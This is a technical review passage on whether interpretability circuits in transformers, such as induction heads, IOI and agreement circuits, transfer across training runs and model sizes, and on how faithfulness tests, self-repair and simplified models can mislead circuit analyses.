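Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 2 in one training run has no special relation to head 2 in the next. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model track noun phrases. As stated, this finding can't apply to any other model. Researchers who claim that two models have the same circuit need to say what should match.

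Trott proposes five kinds of match, which he calls axes of correspondence. Induction heads do well on at least four of them.

| Axis | What has to match | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the components do | Found in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Appear at similar points |
| Positional | Their layer, counted from the start or relative to total depth | Found at similar relative depths |
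| Relational | How they connect to other components | Work with a previous-token head |
| Configurational | Their place or shape in the space of weights or activations | Trott knows of no test |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Circuits with the same function can still differ on the other axes, as induction heads that use Q-composition differ from those that use K-composition.

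### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott applied the developmental and positional axes to one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, the head that attends to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds. For every head, he measured the average share of each token's attention that went to the token just before it, using ten English stories.

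At all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The heads' growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But 12 of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so any two curves that stay flat and then climb at about the same time will correlate strongly. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

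Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and positions matched even less well between model sizes. The positional results also changed when Trott used a different measure, which compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, but the timing results did not.

He measured only where the heads attend, not what they output or whether removing them changes the model's predictions. Two heads that both attend to the previous token may therefore have different functions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that more complex heads also appeared at similar points in training in Pythia 14M and Pythia 410M. These heads may help a model choose between the senses of an ambiguous word.

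### What stayed and what moved in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
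- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated the importance of every connection in the model and looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

For IOI, they also tested whether the algorithm stayed the same. They first worked out the circuit in Pythia 160M at the end of training. Its main steps match GPT-2 Small's, but in the last step, copy suppression heads help the name movers by lowering the wrong name's score. They then scored each step by dividing the effect of removing the heads that perform it by the effect of removing everything that could have performed it. In a made-up example, if removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the right name's lead by 1.5, and removing all the earlier heads' input lowers it by 2, the score is 75%.

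The scores measure how much a model relies on the steps found in Pythia 160M. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed fairly stable through the rest of training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (Pythia 70M doesn't learn the task.) This is good evidence that the main steps recur as models grow. But when a score is 55%, other components may be responsible for much of the effect, and a larger model could use them in ways that the Pythia 160M circuit doesn't show.

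The heads that carried out the steps changed much more. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed about the same. The main head for predicting the next item in a series also lost its role late in training, just as a head six layers later took over. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports similar changes for subject-verb agreement. Early in Pythia 1B's training, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the models examined had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. If a function can move between heads within one training run, its location in one trained model is a poor guide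 to its location in another.

The circuits differed in more than location. The larger models used duplicate token heads for IOI, but Pythia 160M did not. In GPT-2 Small, the counterparts of the copy suppression heads lower the correct name's score, so the Pythia models resemble GPT-2 Medium more in this respect.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.9 for years. Larger models have more heads, so a circuit that takes up a constant share of the model will also grow. The correlations therefore don't show that larger models use more complicated algorithms.

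The similar timing across sizes may come from the training data. All Pythia models learn from the same text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, whatever their size. In that case, a model family trained on different text might develop the same heads in a different order. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

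A few findings hold in more than one model family. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reproduced earlier results on what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. In both GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, attention layers had the most influence on whether the output followed the learned fact or the prompt, and particular heads specialized in handling the conflict.

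### Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the usual methods to a much larger model, Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They focused on how the model turns the correct option into the letter A, B, C or D, and left aside how it identifies that option.

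They found that 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers produced 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. Working backwards from these components, they pieced together two main steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the final token to the text of the correct option and bring information about it to the final position.
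2. "Correct letter" heads use this information in their queries. They attend to the matching letter and raise its score.

The general arrangement resembles GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, where S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, but the tasks and signals differ.

The researchers understood less about what determines where the correct letter heads attend. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without any loss of performance. This is expected, because any four points fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted. To test whether those dimensions represent "first item, second item" and so on, or just the four letters, the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. The compressed heads then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the dimensions seem to represent partly the order and partly the usual letters.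 When the options had numbers instead, Chinchilla did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Other parts of the circuit also remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because later layers compensated. The 13 MLP layers among the 45 components mostly favoured one or two letters each, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't examine their neurons.

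The study shows that patching and attribution can work on a model of this size, but it doesn't test whether circuits transfer across sizes. When asked to give the letter of the answer, the Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, which is about chance, while the largest scored 68%. The smaller models therefore had no working circuit to compare with the largest model's. The researchers think the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard. If so, a small model trained on the format might learn it, and researchers could then compare its circuit with the largest model's.

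### Predicting the larger model's circuit

The studies above analyze each model separately and then compare the results. Shao and colleagues instead tried to predict which components matter in a larger model from those that matter in a smaller one. For Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, their method works like this:

1. Score each of the smaller model's 528 heads and MLP layers by its importance for a task. Call the list of scores s.
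2. Multiply s by a learned matrix W to get 700 predicted scores, one for each head and MLP layer in the larger model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, and run the larger model with each component's output set to m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted. A component with m near 1 works almost normally.
4. Adjust W so that the larger model's predictions stay close to its normal ones while the average m stays small.

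In the zero-shot test, they trained W on five tasks and used it on a sixth, so the smaller model's scores were the only information about the new task. Training W requires running the larger model many times, but W can be reused for other tasks.

To evaluate a predicted circuit, Shao and colleagues kept different proportions of the highest-scoring components and measured faithfulness at each proportion. The score is the area under the resulting curve. They compared zero-shot circuits with circuits predicted using a random, untrained W and with circuits found by direct attribution, which estimates each component's importance in the larger model itself. The table gives averages over six tasks for Llama-3 and five for Qwen-2.5.

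| Smaller and larger model | Random alignment | Direct attribution | Zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

A score of 0.25 is the area under a curve that stays at zero until half the components are kept and then rises in a straight line to one, so it doesn't mean that a circuit recovers a quarter of the behaviour. A useless ranking could produce this curve, which may be why so many of the failures score exactly 0.25.

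From 1B to 3B, zero-shot transfer scored higher on average than direct attribution, which Shao and colleagues call the "gold" circuit and label an upper bound. Because transfer beat it, the gold circuit can't be the ground truth. It is a gradient-based estimate, and here it was sometimes a bad one. Transfer's whole advantage came from addition and subtraction, where direct attribution scored 0.26 and 0.25, no better than random, while transfer scored 0.51 and 0.49. On the other four tasks, direct attribution was slightly ahead, with an average of 0.44 against 0.41.

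A mismatch with the reference circuit is therefore weak evidence that a predicted circuit is wrong. A match doesn't prove it right either, since several different circuits can pass the same test. Support for a predicted circuit comes from how the larger model behaves when only that circuit works normally.

The transfer does seem to use information from the smaller model. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's scores before applying W, the average fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Matching components by relative depth alone gave 0.25, so approximate position was not enough to reach 0.44. But "zero-shot" overstates the arithmetic results, because the training tasks for the addition test included subtraction, and vice versa.

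Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size between the models grows. The Llama-3 results only partly support this. Zero-shot transfer from the 1B model scored about the same on the 8B model as on the 3B model. Relative to the direct attribution score, it fell from 116% to 63% because direct attribution worked much better on the 8B model. Transfer to the 8B model also scored lower from the 3B model than from the 1B model, although the 3B model is closer in size. The drop is clearer in Qwen-2.5, because zero-shot scores there are barely above random even when one model is only twice the size of the other.

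A low score doesn't show that two models use different mechanisms. The method also failed on IOI from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, scoring 0.25 compared with 1.42 for direct attribution, even though Merullo and colleagues had found mostly the same kinds of heads in both models. A high score shows that W can find components that matter in the larger model, but not that they do the same thing as their counterparts in the smaller one.

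### Shared directions instead of shared heads

Attention heads may be the wrong thing to compare. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random starting points and found that heads in the middle layers varied the most, particularly in deeper models. The residual stream was comparatively stable.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for a match in the vectors at a chosen layer. He tries to find a core, which is a small set of directions that carries everything a task needs. A direction belongs in the core only if it varies between inputs and changing it would affect the output.

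To find such directions, Schiffman collects the vectors for many inputs in a matrix H, after subtracting their average. A second matrix, J, records how sensitive the task's output is to a small change in each vector. The method then splits the product of the two into components, ordered by importance:

H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

The core is the space spanned by the columns of Hᵀ U_r, where U_r contains the first r columns of U. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task when only the core is kept, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when the core is removed.

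Schiffman first tried this on one-layer, 64-dimensional transformers trained to predict a four-state Markov chain, in which each state repeats with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next. Three models trained from different seeds had almost unrelated weights, but each had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, close to the best possible 75%, while removing it reduced accuracy to chance level, about 25%. The three cores were nearly perpendicular, but a linear map could translate almost perfectly between them.

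Schiffman also fitted a linear map to how the vector in the core changes from one token to the next. The map's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches and rotates vectors, closely matched those of the chain. This match shows that the core keeps the states apart, but not that the model computes the transitions there, because the chain itself generated the test sequences. If the core gives each state its own point, and the four points don't lie in one plane, the vector jumps between these points with the chain's probabilities, so the fitted map must have the chain's eigenvalues.

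The second experiment used two-layer transformers trained to add modulo 53. Their cores formed when the models began to generalize, around epoch 800. Without assuming circles in advance, Schiffman found that adding 1 to the sum rotated the vector in the core, as expected from the circular representations described earlier. But the models used different sets of circles.

With continued weight decay, the cores also grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions over 20,000 epochs. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed to make the model fail rose sharply, because the models were storing more copies of the same computation. The size of a core therefore depends on training time as well as the task.

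### One axis for agreement, two sites for IOI

Schiffman then studied six pretrained models from four families: GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B.

For subject-verb agreement, the core in each model was a single direction in a late layer. For IOI, a core at the final token alone was sufficient but not necessary, so Schiffman extracted a second core at the repeated name (the second "John"). The table gives the range over the six models. A score of 1 means the model always ranks the options correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always reverses them.

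| | Agreement | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1 | 16 to 143, over both sites |
| Only the core kept | 0.91 or higher | above 0.99 |
| Core removed | 0.25 or lower | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| Core flipped | 0.10 or lower | below 0.07 when flipped at either site |

Flipping the agreement direction changed the probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01, and that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman adjusted this direction at every step of generating longer texts, the models produced phrases such as "all men is created equal". They also confused "has" and "have", which had not been used to find the direction.

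Removing the information about number lowered the scores to 0.25 or less, although it should have left the models guessing, with scores near 0.5. The rest of the vector must have made the wrong verb more likely, perhaps because it contains information about other nouns, such as "cabinets".

Schiffman compared the models by checking whether sentences that scored high on one model's agreement direction also scored high on another's. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is inevitable, because every model that gets verb agreement right must separate singular sentences from plural ones. But the correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the subject and the distracting noun were singular or plural, so the models also share some finer distinctions.

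For IOI, Schiffman fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the final token. He then replaced the first core with the one from a sentence in which the other name repeats, and the map predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second core. Another model's map, after translation between the two models' coordinates, predicted 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map and 0% when the translation was shuffled. This is the strongest evidence here of similarity between model families, because it tests how two stages of a computation are related and not only what information is present at one stage.

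Shao and colleagues also cite earlier work that found similar mechanisms in transformers and Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention. If that holds generally, some similarities between models come from the task or the training text rather than the transformer architecture.

### Is a shared subspace a shared algorithm?

A core shows what information a model uses and where it is, but not how the model computes it. For example, two models could have the same late-layer direction for singular and plural but find the subject of the sentence in different ways.

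For example, Adhikari's two-head model of indirect object identification (IOI) would probably pass a two-site test like Schiffman's. One of its heads roughly subtracts the name in third position, so swapping the vector at that position should reverse the answer. At the final token, one direction separates the right name from the wrong one, and the head's OV matrix is a linear map between the two positions. GPT-2 Small also passes the test, but it solves the task mostly by changing where its name-mover heads attend.

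If changing the vector at the repeated name reverses the answer, the model must be using that position, and the borrowed map suggests that different model families pass on similar information from there. On Trott's axes, this is good evidence of a functional match and some evidence of a configurational one. It provides little evidence of a relational match, because Schiffman doesn't identify the heads that connect the two sites. Schiffman regards these details as accidents of a particular training run. That is reasonable if the goal is to steer a model, but the details matter for predicting how it will behave on unusual inputs, such as sentences in which the repeated name isn't third.

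### From six layers to one

Apart from Schiffman's Markov and modular-addition models, every model in these comparisons was trained on large amounts of natural text. The smallest of these pretrained models, Pythia 14M, has six layers, and none of them resembles a one-layer model trained on 60 symbolic sequences. So finding the same circuit in two pretrained models is not evidence that a one-layer symbolic model has it too.

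The Pythia models compared differ mainly in depth and width, and share the same training text, prediction task and use of separate embedding matrices. Tigges and colleagues find the same IOI steps in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that increasing model size within this range doesn't replace the algorithm. This result doesn't show how a rigid format, a vocabulary of eight tokens or missing MLP layers would affect the circuit, because no Pythia model has any of these.

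Schiffman used the same method on small symbolic models and large pretrained ones, but on different tasks: Markov chains and modular addition for the small models, and agreement and IOI for the large ones. The study shows that the method works on both kinds of model, but Schiffman did not look for a small model's mechanism in a large one. A direct test could extract cores from GPT-2 Small and from a small model trained on symbolic IOI, then trace which heads write to and read from those cores in each model.

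## How a circuit can pass its tests and still mislead

The comparisons so far assume that researchers have interpreted each model correctly. A claim that a circuit transfers from a small model to a large one depends on both interpretations and on a sound way to compare them. Any of the three can be wrong, and researchers can misinterpret even a two-layer model.

### What an attention pattern can show

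In code and formulas, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". The textbook method keeps the open brackets in a stack, so a researcher might expect a transformer to have a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier work had reported such heads.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't show the expected attention pattern, and the patterns varied with the random seed. Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two patterns by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. Over 40 seeds, the average difference was 2.20 with position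 embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. The random patterns spread attention over many tokens, so 2.85 is far from the maximum; two heads that each put all their attention on a different token would differ by 2 at every position. The models clearly didn't settle on one pattern across seeds, but these differences don't measure how differently the models computed their answers.

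A model can even solve the bracket-matching task while attending equally to every token, in which case its attention pattern contains no information about the task. Suppose the first layer marks each bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer gives the two brackets of a matched pair exactly opposite outputs. In the average over "( [ ]", the outputs for "[" and "]" cancel, leaving only "(", so the MLP can predict ")". Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer of this kind can handle sequences of any length, and models they forced to attend equally reached over 99% accuracy.

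The degree to which matched pairs cancelled out was a better guide to behaviour. In models with a simplified first layer, more complete cancellation was associated with higher accuracy on sequences about 16 times longer than the training sequences, and training the models to cancel more completely improved that accuracy. But cancellation depends on what the head writes as well as where it attends, so a researcher can't see it in the attention weights alone.

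Inspecting a single weight matrix can also mislead. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can, with high probability, produce a close approximation of any given smaller transformer. It can also produce two models that compute different functions but have one chosen matrix in common, so inspecting that matrix alone cannot tell them apart. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

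Conversely, a familiar pattern can appear in a model whose layers learned nothing. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and MLP layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding. The table gives median accuracy over ten seeds.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
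|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recalling the value that followed a marker | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

With enough dimensions, training can find embeddings that steer the vectors into a few directions in which the random layers already do the right computation. Training only the unembedding didn't reach near-perfect accuracy on any task, so how the input is encoded matters as well as how the output is read.

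The random models also had familiar internal structures. On the recall task, their attention patterns resembled those of an induction circuit, and on modular addition, their number embeddings formed circles. These mechanisms are real, since the models solve the tasks. But a circle or an induction pattern in a small model isn't evidence that training built anything in its layers. Researchers can check whether it did by training the same architecture with frozen random layers and looking for the same pattern.

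If random layers can already support induction, it is less surprising that induction heads appear in models of every size, and finding them in two models is weaker evidence that the models are alike in other ways. Random layers are much worse than trained ones at storing facts. When Zhong and Andreas trained models of width 128 to memorize arbitrary pairings of numbers, the fully trained model recalled 80.5% and the random one 4.5%. The random model had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored less per trainable parameter (0.4 bits compared with 2.9), so the number of parameters doesn't fully explain the difference.

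### Descriptions that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a model before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the most important directions in a head's queries and keys. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

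They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and then simplified the second layer's attention. One method projected the queries and keys onto a few directions. Another put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring token.

| Test sequences | Original model | Queries and keys reduced to a few directions | All attention on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
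| Familiar arrangements of brackets | Perfect | Nearly identical predictions with four directions | Close match |
| New arrangements | Nearly perfect | Considerably different predictions | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% accurate | Fails at some depths where the original succeeds | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A researcher who tested only familiar arrangements would conclude that four directions explain the head. The one-token version is more misleading because it also passes on new arrangements. It fails only on deeper nesting, where it makes the model look better than it is. A simplified version that passes one test on new inputs can therefore still fail another.

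Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code. They reduced one head at a time to 16 directions and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original model got right. For one head that looked like an induction head, agreement on repeated words was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on programming languages the model hadn't seen. There was little difference for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters, or for Java code with deeper nesting. The simplified description therefore understated how well the induction mechanism generalizes, which is what matters for transfer. The compressed queries and keys in Chinchilla 70B had a similar weakness when the answer letters changed.

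A simplified replacement can also give the right output by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed an example with transcoders, which are learned stand-ins for a layer. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input number separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

When Olah trained a transcoder on varied data, it learned almost exactly this. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, for example as 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognizes p and outputs p:

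p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, this feature gives 3 − 2 = 1 on p, so it correctly outputs p. On (1, 1, 0, …) it gives zero. The original layer doesn't treat p specially, but training rewards transcoders for using few features at once, and this feature replaces three.

A small change to the input can reveal the difference. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer changes only its first output. The extra feature raises all three outputs to 1.1, because it responds to the sum of the input numbers. Olah therefore added a penalty for responding to small changes differently from the original layer, which removed the extra feature and left only slight distortions in the others. He calls the work very preliminary. He expects that matching a real model's responses perfectly would be undesirable, because superposition adds small responses that aren't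 part of the mechanism.

The problem applies to any explanation that relies on such a replacement, including the explanation of the two addition paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tests on the original model reduce the risk in that case, though.

### How self-repair hides a component's role

Ablation avoids some of these problems because it changes the original model, but it can understate what a component does. Suppose the lead of "Mary" over "John" is 4.0, of which head A contributes 3.0, head B 0.5 and everything else 0.5. If head B is in a later layer and contributes more when A is missing, ablating A reduces the lead by less than 3.0.

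| Removed | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Everything else | Lead | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | – |
| A | – | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 3.0 | – | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Removing A lowers the lead by only 0.7, although A normally provides three quarters of it. Ablation alone makes A and B look about equally important. Removing both shows how much the model depends on the pair, but a researcher has to know about B to try this.

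Self-repair on this scale occurs in pretrained models. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads limited the damage from removing all three name movers to 5% of the lead. Later layers in Chinchilla 70B may compensate in a similar way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar compensation elsewhere, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. It also cites work on Llama-2 7B, where several parallel paths write the answer during step-by-step reasoning, so the redundancy is present before anyone removes a component.

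Some compensation needs no backup head, because normalization enlarges the remaining contributions when the final vector gets shorter.

Self-repair can distort a comparison between a small model and a large one. A one-layer, attention-only model without normalization has no later component to compensate, so removing a head shows its full effect. If a head in GPT-2 does the same job but has backups, removing it may have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the mechanism doesn't transfer. Comparing each head's direct contribution as well as the drop after ablation would expose the problem, as in the example, where A's direct contribution is 3.0.

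Redundancy also affects automated searches for circuits. If either of two components is enough for a task, a search that removes components one at a time can discard whichever it tries first and must then keep the other. The resulting circuit passes the test in either case.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to find out how many explanations can pass the tests. The networks were MLPs, not transformers. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

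In this network, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 ways per circuit to label the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry out each step. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with values from another input and checked that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

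These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

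Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A small task-trained model learns only one task, so its circuit may have unusually many explanations for its size. A pretrained model learns many tasks but is also far larger, and these experiments don't show whether the effect of more tasks would outweigh the effect of size.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations of a network may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control it. It is a bigger problem for transfer, because two explanations can agree on every input to the small model but make different predictions about a large one. We then can't tell from the small model which explanation to look for in the large one.

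Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five tokens, then a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, after which the model had to copy the target. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands, grouped by how common they were in Pythia's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands as a control. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

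The circuits looked specialized by token frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer tokens were bigger, and circuits for the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits for different bands. But the search also gave inconsistent results within a band. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits for the same band shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either circuit, compared with 36.6% for different bands.

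The researchers then tested the band-specific connections by adding those found for only one band to a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. The added connections therefore seem to fill gaps that many other connections could fill equally well. In every model above 70 million parameters, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

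Whole circuits didn't always transfer so well. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits for common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller size of the circuits for common tokens. Their explanation is plausible, since the asymmetry mostly reversed in the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger.

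A circuit's measured accuracy depends on how strictly researchers test it. Suppose a head sends its output to 20 later components, but the circuit includes only one of those connections. A strict test keeps that one and corrupts the other 19. A looser test keeps all 20, because the head belongs to the circuit. The looser test raised the measured accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 percentage points in Pythia 70M and by 85 in Pythia 1.4B. An incomplete circuit in a large model can look almost complete under the looser test. Much of the evidence on transfer between pretrained models comes from comparing sets of heads, which can't show whether the connections between those heads also match.

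### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known mechanisms. A token at the start of each prompt told the model either to copy an answer from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven of ten small four-layer transformers learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, while removing MLPs did the reverse.

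The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas connections for one frequency band did help with others.

This control shows that the method doesn't find everything interchangeable, but the two rules differ far more than two variants of copying would. For the frequency bands, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed smaller ones. They found that circuits had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band, but it was no longer significant when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages. Some of those replacements damaged the models so badly that little signal remained. The search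 also made one decision about each connection for all token positions, so it couldn't detect bands using the same connection at different positions.

Another test swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in vector at least 94% of the time. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, where the vector may already contain the answer. They show that a model represents the answer the same way across bands, but they are weaker evidence that it computes the answer the same way.

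Circuits that look different may therefore compute the same thing, so low overlap between two models' connections is weak evidence against transfer. Similar scores don't prove that two circuits share a mechanism either, since both of the XOR algorithms fitted one network perfectly. Schiffman's shared subspaces compare information instead of connections, which avoids the first problem but not the second. A more direct test would use inputs on which the two candidate mechanisms give different answers, like the more deeply nested inputs for the bracket models.

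### What a faithfulness score depends on

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test, even when the circuit and model stay the same. GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit originally scored 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested it with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%.

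Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they replaced individual connections instead of whole components. Scores were lower when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, or ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. The original claim was about connections at particular positions. When they tested the circuit that way, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

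The faithfulness score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging the leads first gives a faithfulness of 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% of the lead on the first prompt and 200% on the second, so averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, which gave lower scores on the real data than averaging the percentages. Scores also varied widely between prompts, which fits the circuit's failures on particular sentences described earlier.

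Some of these differences arise because each type of ablation tests something different. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a transformer whose weights were compiled from a short algorithm by a program called Tracr, rather than trained, so the correct circuit should have been known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of symbols so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information and breaks the model. Three automated search methods had appeared to make mistakes on compiled models like this one, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same type of ablation as the search.

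The same issue affects the comparison between the two-head model and GPT-2. GPT-2 has to determine that the next word should be a name, but the small model doesn't, because every answer in its task is a name. All IOI prompts call for a name, so replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves that information, and a circuit can pass the test without the part of GPT-2 that produces it. Replacing the activations with zeros would remove the information. A researcher who uses averages could therefore find that the two circuits match better than the two models do.

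Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on random prompts, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
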